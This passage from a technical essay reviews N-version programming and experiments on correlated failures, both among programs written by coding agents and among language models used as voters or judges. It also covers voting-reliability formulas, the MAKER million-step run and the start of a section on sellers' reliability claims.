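The critics objected mainly to the method, calling the programming casual, the six-page specification too short and the 200 acceptance tests too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the procedure Avizienis himself had published. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while the versions in an earlier experiment by Kelly failed on 27% of his 100 test cases (though Kelly may have chosen difficult cases). Knight and Leveson had kept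 the specification short on purpose. The one for a later experiment at UCLA ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom to design their versions differently.

That UCLA experiment was the critics' best counterevidence, but Knight and Leveson could find no test of independence in its published results. Testing independence requires counting coincident failures. Of the 82 faults that the six UCLA teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson reported that many of the faults behind the coincident failures in their own experiment looked unrelated.

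The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure of the whole system. Joseph argued that a voted system fails only when several versions give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted a system failure whenever most versions failed on the same input, because a system that returns no answer has not delivered the service. The right definition depends on whether the system has a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and switches the signals to red whenever they disagree. In that system, a disagreement causes a delay, and only a shared wrong answer is dangerous.

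NASA's experiment did the most to settle whether versions fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on 20 versions from four universities, developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended. The team, which included Kelly, also found that failures were not independent.

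The critics' objection about scale was stronger. Versions of one small program, written mostly by people with under a year of professional experience, can't show how strongly versions of other software fail together. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this in 1986, claiming only that failures were not independent for their problem. They advised against relying on independence in systems where lives are at stake.

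Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of about 0.004% for groups of three versions, far below the 0.07% of the average single version. The published failure counts imply that the rate for groups would have been about 0.0001% if versions had failed independently.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Once an agent has written a program, the program doesn't change, and it behaves like any other software. The experiment therefore measures the quality of agents' code, and its results don't apply to an agent that answers customers or issues refunds itself.

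Ron and colleagues gave the original specification, the 15 examples and the comparison function to 23 models running in five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model tried to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the 21 that failed, 12 produced no usable program and five produced programs that crashed immediately.

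On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 accepted programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Within each language, the gap was much wider. Ron and colleagues observed 419 coincident failures in each of the three, against 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. (The Shape of Code gets somewhat different figures for each language but reaches the same conclusion.)

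The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program must find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

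The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools. Switching language or tool mostly did not change which inputs caused failures. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that explanation fits other failures better than this one. The specification was clear about whether points fit inside a circle, but it was ambiguous about how to compare certain angles, for example, and programs by one Gemini model failed because they chose the other reading.

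### What voting gained for the agents' programs

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs (17,296 groups) and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the fall comes from one bad program. The 48 programs failed 18,597 times in total, and the worst of them accounted for 10,469 of those failures, or 56%. The other 47 failed 173 times each on average.

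The published counts exactly fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst one, fail on the same 419 inputs, and two other programs both fail on ten other inputs. Under this pattern, a group of three gets the 419 inputs wrong whenever at least two of its members are among the 18, which happens in 31% of groups. This reproduces both the average of 131 failures per group and the number of groups that never failed. The table's figures for voting without the worst program are calculated from the same pattern.

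| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million, all 48 programs | 387 | 131 |
| Average failures per million, without the worst program | 173 | 123 |
| Share with no failures in a million | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

On the 419 hard inputs, 18 of the 48 programs fail, so Eckhardt and Lee's θ is 37.5%. A vote of three lowers the failure rate on these inputs only to 31%, and a vote of five would lower it to 27%. On nearly all other inputs, at most one program fails, and the vote removes the failure. Voting therefore protects a user who might otherwise pick the one terrible program, but it does little about the mistake that more than a third of the programs share. Using a vote of three instead of a single program raises the chance of having no failures in a million inputs from 56% to 68%.

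The ratio of 429 to 115 understates the dependence, because an input on which 18 programs fail counts once, the same as an input on which two fail. Groups of three programs averaged 131 failures per million, compared with the roughly 0.3 expected if failures had been independent.

A longer acceptance test would have been a strong alternative to voting. The worst program had about a 12% chance of passing its 200 tests, but it would almost certainly have failed at least one of another 1,000. With 10,000 tests, each of the 18 programs would have had at least a 98% chance of failing one or more. None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed on any of the million inputs, so choosing Codex would also have worked, though nobody could have known this in advance.

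Testing on this scale requires correct answers to compare with, which Ron and colleagues got from a reference program. Without one, a developer could generate many versions and look for inputs on which they disagree. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, the majority was right on every input, and each of the 429 shared failures would have shown up as a disagreement. The developer could then study those inputs, find the geometry mistake and ship one corrected program. Ron and colleagues also suggest using correlated faults to find ambiguous parts of a specification.

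The study uses a single specification and one program per configuration, so a rerun would change the exact counts. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models' training data may include discussions of it.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers many more problems. It used 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style, about 200,000 in total. The researchers chose problems of middling difficulty. They excluded a problem as too easy if more than half of the earlier AI-written programs for it passed at least 95% of its tests, and as too hard if fewer than half passed at least a third. Each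 problem had ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

They first discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs with failures, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the number expected by chance is F₁ · F₂ / T. Significantly more shared failures than that occurred in 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

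They then simulated majority votes among three or five programs, and called a group reliable on a problem if its majority passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (Pooling all the programs that passed the basic tests gives 68% fully correct, so the 0.88 depends heavily on how the researchers averaged over problems.)

Whether a rise of 0.02 or 0.03 is disappointing depends on how large a gain was possible. Nogueira and colleagues estimated how reliable each group would have been if every program had failed the same number of tests, but at random. They subtracted the average reliability of the group's members from this estimate to get the gain that independence would give, and they report the fraction of it that voting achieved.

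| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models matters most. A team that asks one model for five versions gets about a quarter of the gain it would get if the versions failed independently, and rewording the prompt hardly helps. The gain also depends on which models the team combines. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five programs. For one pair of weak models, a vote among five programs was less reliable than the average program in the vote.

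Even so, no combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Adding a weaker model means the strong one can be outvoted when it is right.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had made the same mistake, although their 16 different failure patterns made them look diverse. The task was to work out which cells of a grid are connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of the arrangement of the cells. On another problem, many programs looped through every step instead of using a direct formula, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

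The failures of stronger models were less similar to those of other models, so newer models may do better. The models in this study were mostly small or old, and none came close to the best of late 2026. Ron and colleagues used stronger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and still found the same mistake in more than a third of the accepted programs. Contest problems may also make voting look more effective than it would be for ordinary software, as Nogueira and colleagues point out, because they have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour. Specifications for ordinary software are more ambiguous, so different versions are more likely to misread them in the same way.

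### Whether redundancy pays without independence

N-version programming may be worthwhile even if the versions do not fail independently. Hatton (1997), in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, argued that the useful comparison is with a single program that costs as much as all the versions together. In his view, voting among three ordinary versions improved reliability more than the best development methods of the time could improve a single program, even though the three versions shared some failures. He concluded that diverse versions would pay for themselves in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

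The Knight-Leveson data support him at first sight. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that an average group of three failed 19 times less often than an average single version. But the factor dropped to 11 when they removed the worst of the 27 versions, and to 7 when they removed the worst four. It rose again, to between 14 and 92, for most smaller sets of better versions. As with the agents' programs, much of the initial advantage came from a single bad version.

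Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues found roughly the opposite in NASA's data. NASA had tested its versions under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. In the condition where single versions failed least, on 38 inputs per million, voting among three versions only halved the failure rate. In a condition where single versions failed on 0.64% of inputs, voting cut the rate by a factor of 64. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to measure this trend, but the conflicting results mean that nobody can assume voting will keep its advantage as programs improve.

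Testing tends to make versions more alike. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the set less diverse. If a team checks all its versions against the same tests, the faults left in each version are the ones those tests miss.

Others have argued for writing one good program. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha asked in 2001 how a team with a fixed budget should divide its effort, and found that concentrating on a single version was almost always better. That argument depends on versions being expensive. An agent can now write a second and third version for very little money, so a developer can have them without taking much effort away from the first. But agents have also made testing and code review cheaper, and neither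 2026 study compared voting with spending the same money on those.

On the evidence so far, Hatton is right that voting can help even when versions don't fail independently, and it helps most when the developer can't tell good versions from bad. A developer who can test extensively should probably first use testing to choose the best single program. If versions are still worth adding, they should come from different models of similar strength. The developer also needs outputs that a voter can compare exactly. Knight and Leveson had to supply a special function to compare decimal numbers so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. Outputs such as a web page or a written report would be much harder to match.

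None of this restores the saving in testing that independent failures would have allowed. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that diversity brings some increase in reliability, but that the reliability of a particular voted system is still hard to determine, because somebody has to measure how often its versions fail together. For very low failure rates, measuring this is as hard as measuring the system's reliability directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, therefore hold that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at those rates. An assessor can still test the three programs and their voter as one system, but needs about 10,000 tests without a failure to claim a failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, as many as for a single program.

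## Correlated errors across models and what voting adds

In the coding experiments, the voters were programs written by language models. A company running a live service can also use the models themselves as voters, either by sending each request to several models and acting on the majority answer or by having a panel of models judge one agent's work. As with the programs, the benefit depends on how often the voters fail on the same inputs.

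### Ways to measure shared error

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so their overall agreement is weak evidence of shared mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If they failed independently, both would be wrong on 40 questions. The table compares two such pairs. The first pair is wrong together on 100 questions and picks the same wrong option on 60 of them. The second is wrong together on 40 and picks the same wrong option on 24.

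| Measure | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, all questions | 76% | 66% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.38 | 0 |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.03 |

One measure of shared errors is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It excludes agreement on right answers, but doesn't distinguish pairs that are often wrong together from pairs that rarely are. Another measure is the correlation between the two models' errors, with each answer scored as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. It corrects for the models' error rates, but treats two different wrong answers as the same failure.

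Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two corrections in a measure called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. It is 65.3% for both pairs, so the first pair scores (76 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.31. CAPA can also use the probability a model gives to each option. With these probabilities, two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike, although their top answers differ.

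When answers are numbers, researchers can correlate the sizes of the models' errors. Two models that both guess about ten times too high share an error even if their guesses differ slightly.

The measure an operator needs depends on what happens when models disagree. If disagreements go to a human, errors go undetected only when the models give the same wrong answer. If the system has no fallback, the service fails on any input where most models fail.

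### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

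They then estimated which factors raise agreement between two models. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture added 7.6, and higher accuracy in both models added 5.0. Buying models from two vendors therefore gives an operator less independence than it may seem to, especially if both vendors' models are accurate.

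Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ratings for 450 résumé-job pairs. The sizes of the errors correlated at about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. Human raters may disagree about a résumé, so some of this correlation could reflect one rater's taste.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar, as measured by CAPA. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment on code, stronger models had less in common with the rest, but the two results may not conflict. Most of the other models in that experiment were much weaker, so they probably made mistakes that the stronger models avoided.

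In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They give no chance level for this figure. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. The chance level would be higher if the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, partly because that share is always 100% when only one model misses a question.

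A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models had failed independently, the majority would have been right on more than 98%. Still, the average model was right on 74.6%, and the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15. The vote would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

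At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of the collective knowledge that Manrique and colleagues infer from it.

### Repeated runs of one model and runs of different models

The easiest way to get several votes is to run one model several times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much this helps on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions and measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

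They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share, and a remainder that belongs to the single run. Let μ be the model's overall bias, A the variance of its average error across questions, and B the variance of the remainders. If N runs are independent apart from the shared part, the expected squared error of their average is

μ² + A + B/N

Averaging more runs reduces only the last term. For the typical model, A made up 91% of the variance, and averaging 30 runs reduced the size of the error by 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

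Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation between the runs' errors after subtracting the shared part. The runs did not influence one another, and they had errors in common only because the same model was answering the same question.

The errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 when both answers came from one model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for effective sample size, 30 runs of one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.7. Fortuna and Bertalanič also correlated the models' average errors on each question. The raw correlation was 0.83, but a few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated it. Methods that limit the influence of those questions gave 0.64 to 0.67.

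Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used a single model, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model team. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the agents' answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged, so an operator might mistake the agents' convergence for accuracy.

All 15 models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the size of these effects may differ in the best current models.

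### Why models fail together

Errors in the answer key are the easiest cause to check. If the key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer appear to fail together. Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible key errors. Removing these questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong keys explain little of the correlation in their data. As models improve, wrong keys will probably account for a larger fraction of apparent shared failures, because real ones will become rarer while the errors in the key remain.

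Some questions are also hard for any model. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two asked about a resolution whose text the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling from after their training data ended. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tend to avoid. One was faulty because an option read "thirty percent (10%)". But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions in their data, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why better models are more alike.

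The remaining possible cause is training. Developers use much of the same public text, and models may learn the same misconceptions from it. In the Fermi experiment, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this shared tendency explained only 17% of the typical model's question-level variance. Goel and colleagues found that accuracy and similarity rose together more clearly in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later stage of training contributes. None of these studies isolates the effect of shared text. Isolating it would require training otherwise similar models on separate collections of text.

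The remedy depends on the cause. An operator can correct a wrong key, supply a missing document or give a model a calculator. Adding voters does not fix these problems if the new voters share them.

### Predicting and decomposing shared error

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests whether the way models write predicts which of them will share wrong answers. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Two responses have structure in common if they take up much less space compressed together than separately. To remove the effects of length and letter frequencies, they repeated the calculation with the bytes of each response shuffled and kept only the shared structure that the shuffled versions did not explain.

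Pairs of models whose writing was less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjustment for the models' ability and the meaning of their responses. The chance level was based on the other 36 models' answers to each question, so it allows for wrong options that many models choose. The average rank correlation was −0.22, so differences in writing account for about 5% of the variation in shared errors. When Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models for diversity, a majority vote gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in other groups of equal ability. That is a useful gain for a method that needs no answer key, but it would lower a 1% failure rate only to 0.9%.

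Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied two models that check the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + r · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models drawn from 15 open models in five families. In one set-up, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set-up, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner chosen for diversity may also be less accurate.

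By the formula, making models more diverse reduces joint acceptance by a larger proportion when each model accepts few false claims. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 and improving both models to 15% lowers it further, to 6.8%. If each model accepts only 1% of false claims, the first term is close to zero, and the same change in r lowers joint acceptance by more than a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%. That is still well above the 0.01% expected if the errors were independent.

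Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on how often both models accept a false claim. The method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without the right answers this looks the same as a correct verdict. An operator could use the method to show that two checkers share errors, but not to show that failures are rare, which requires an upper limit.

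### The ceiling on combining models

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how low voting could push the error rate with unlimited models. They considered yes-or-no questions and models with the same error rate ε. In their model, each system has a hidden score on every question and fails when the score falls below a threshold. If any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the error rate that remains is

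Φ(Φ^(−1)(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 10% and ρ at 0.5, unlimited models would still be wrong on 3.5% of questions. With ρ at 0.78, they would be wrong on 7.3%. Turkmen and colleagues also proved that choosing the most accurate models is always best if errors are independent. With correlated errors, a weaker model that fails elsewhere can add more.

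Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because it estimates how often a large group fails together from how often pairs do. Suppose three models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and each pair is wrong together on 40, which gives a pairwise correlation of 0.33. All three might fail on the same 40 questions. A majority would then be wrong on 40, and no method of choosing among the three answers could do better. Or each pair might fail on its own separate set of 40. Each question would then get a correct answer from at least one model, but the majority would be wrong on 120, more than any model alone.

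Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore recommends measuring β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that returns one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to one chosen model, can be right on at most a share 1 − β of the questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so β was 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A hidden-score model like Turkmen and colleagues', fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted only 2.1%. The ratio of observed to predicted β grew with the number of language models, from 1 for pairs to 2.5 for all 67.

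(The hidden scores have a higher correlation than the errors themselves, 0.78 against 0.53 in these data. Chen found that using 0.53 by mistake would make the gap look like a factor of 32.)

The ceiling depends heavily on the format of the questions. On 79 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, there were ten questions that every model missed. When dozens of models choose from a list of options, at least one usually guesses right. The free-answer figure is more relevant to agents, whose work seldom comes with a list of options.

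An operator may not be able to achieve the accuracy that a perfect choice of model for each question would give. On a mixture of benchmarks, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect choice would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to use. The most successful achieved 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero, and a language model given the task sent every question to the best model.

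Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones. Diversity helped when the models were of similar quality. Voting among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than voting among three runs of the best one, and the error correlation was 0.42 rather than 0.80. On the mathematics problems, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

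### Panels of judges

Shared errors also weaken the oracle when it is a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the formula for effective sample size gives

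9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Identifying the best judge and weighting the judges by accuracy both require labelled data, but the weighting hardly improved the vote. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

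The result matters most for unanimous verdicts, because an assessor might accept them without review. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority was wrong on 37% of the remaining pairs. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to call in an expert, but experts also need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

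Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a defensible minority reading, but this can't fully explain the shortfall. The nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a test with fixed right answers. When Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, this kind of difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. That grouping would not detect any pairs that are easy for people but hard for every model.

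### A common cause and a voter that can fail

Safety engineers often model shared failures by assuming that a fixed fraction of a component's failures have a cause that disables all its copies at once. *More Agents, More Reliable?* applies this idea to a vote among three agents. Let γ be the fraction of the strongest agent's failures that have a common cause, and let p_min be that agent's failure probability. The chance of a common failure is

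c = γ · p_min

The remaining part of each agent's failure probability, (p_a − c) / (1 − c), is independent of the others. The vote fails if the common cause strikes or if at least two agents fail independently. Call the total chance of this Φ_v. The software that combines the answers can also fail, with probability v, so the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) · Φ_v

When three agents each fail on 1% of demands, a system that votes on their outputs fails on 0.03% if the agents fail independently and the voter never fails. If a tenth of the agents' failures have a common cause, the system fails on 0.12%, four times as often. If the voter also fails on 0.5% of demands, the system fails on 0.62%, and if the voter fails on 1%, the system is less reliable than a single agent. Adding agents can't bring the system's failure rate below the voter's.

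When the agents have unequal failure rates, the common cause may hardly matter. If they fail on 1%, 10% and 40% of demands, the vote fails on 4.4% when γ is 0 and 4.5% when γ is 1. Nearly all these failures occur when the two weaker agents outvote the strongest, which would fail on only 1% by itself.

The paper's case study is close to this. Three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for a chemical. Each model processed each of nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 87 valid runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed in 30 of 90. The table gives the estimated ranges for the failure probability, assuming that 80% of use involves substances with several hazard statements.

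| System | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Vote of three, voter fails on 0.1% | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote of three, voter fails on 5% | 8.3% to 10.8% |

Voting failed less often than the weakest model, but not clearly less often than the best. If the voter itself failed on 5% of demands, most of the advantage over the middle model would disappear.

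The vote failed once in 90 recorded runs, a lower rate than the estimate for the three-model system suggested. The failure arose in the combining rule, which required the other two models to agree after a server error removed Gemini's answer. One of those two left out a hazard statement. The reliability model did not include this fallback, so an operator should test the voter with missing answers as well as wrong ones.

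If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. This is weak evidence that the two models fail on different inputs, because all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and Qwen's were on three, out of seven with several hazard statements. If each model's failing substances were drawn at random from those seven, there would be a 57% chance of no overlap.

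Nine substances are also too few to rank the systems, and the researchers did not select them at random. The main estimates treat the ten runs on each substance as independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range widened to 5% to 41% for the vote and 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini. They also assumed the usage profile. The study is more useful as a template than as a measurement. An operator with several hundred randomly drawn demands could use the same formulas and compare the result with direct tests of the vote.

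### A million steps without an error

Voting among runs of a single model has nevertheless worked very well in one case. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model.

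MAKER uses a separate call to the model for each move and repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other. If a single call is wrong with probability e, and all wrong calls give the same answer, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))^k)

Suppose e is 1 in 1,000, roughly the rate that Meyerson and colleagues observed for answers of normal length. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

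This calculation assumes that errors in repeated calls are independent, which was far from true of the Fermi questions, where a model mostly makes the same mistake every time. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1-mini usually chose the right move and occasionally slipped. Nearly all of its error was therefore in the earlier formula's B term, which repeated runs reduce, and very little was in A.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors recurred on the same moves by testing 10,000 random moves twice. No move was wrong both times, but each trial had only about ten errors, so the check could have missed repeatable errors even if they made up a quarter of the total. In the full run, the model did get some moves wrong repeatedly, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because both were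 signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- **The method was known.** The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model only had to apply it.
- **Each call needed very little context.** It received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The error rate did not rise with the number of disks, unlike in Ruiqi Zhao's arithmetic experiments, where longer tasks made the same steps harder.
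- **Every move had one right answer in a fixed format.** The voter could count identical answers and needed no judgement about whether two answers meant the same thing.
- **The researchers could calculate the right answers.** They used them to measure error rates, choose a model and set the required lead before starting.
- **The right move was always the most likely answer.** If the model had been wrong 60% of the time on even one move, a lead of three votes would have selected the wrong move with a 77% chance.

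Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to study whether models can carry out a long plan, and left open how a system would divide a less orderly task into suitable steps.

Parts of an agent's work resemble the puzzle. When a billing agent copies an invoice number into a form, there is one right answer and the agent will probably make only occasional slips, so three or more votes could remove most of them. But when it decides whether a customer's explanation justifies a refund, it may misread the policy in the same way every time. An operator can tell these two kinds of error apart by rerunning the agent from the same point on steps it got wrong. Voting will help on steps where most of the reruns are right, but will make the mistake more consistent where most are wrong.

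## What a seller of an agent product can truthfully claim

Few buyers can run thousands of test tasks before choosing an agent, so most depend on the seller's claims about its reliability. Sellers mainly offer accuracy percentages, benchmark scores, uptime agreements and guarantees, none of which is a failure rate for the buyer's own work.

### What sellers state now

An accuracy percentage means little unless the buyer knows what the seller tested. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model was effective only on academic text, although Workado claimed to have developed it using blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Even if the tool was 98% accurate on academic text,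 a customer with equal amounts of academic and general-purpose text would get only about 76% accuracy.

Benchmark scores at least measure performance on a known set of tasks. A seller can truthfully state that an agent completed 80% of the tasks in a named benchmark, but hard tasks and faulty graders make the score a poor guide to how often the agent will send a wrong refund.

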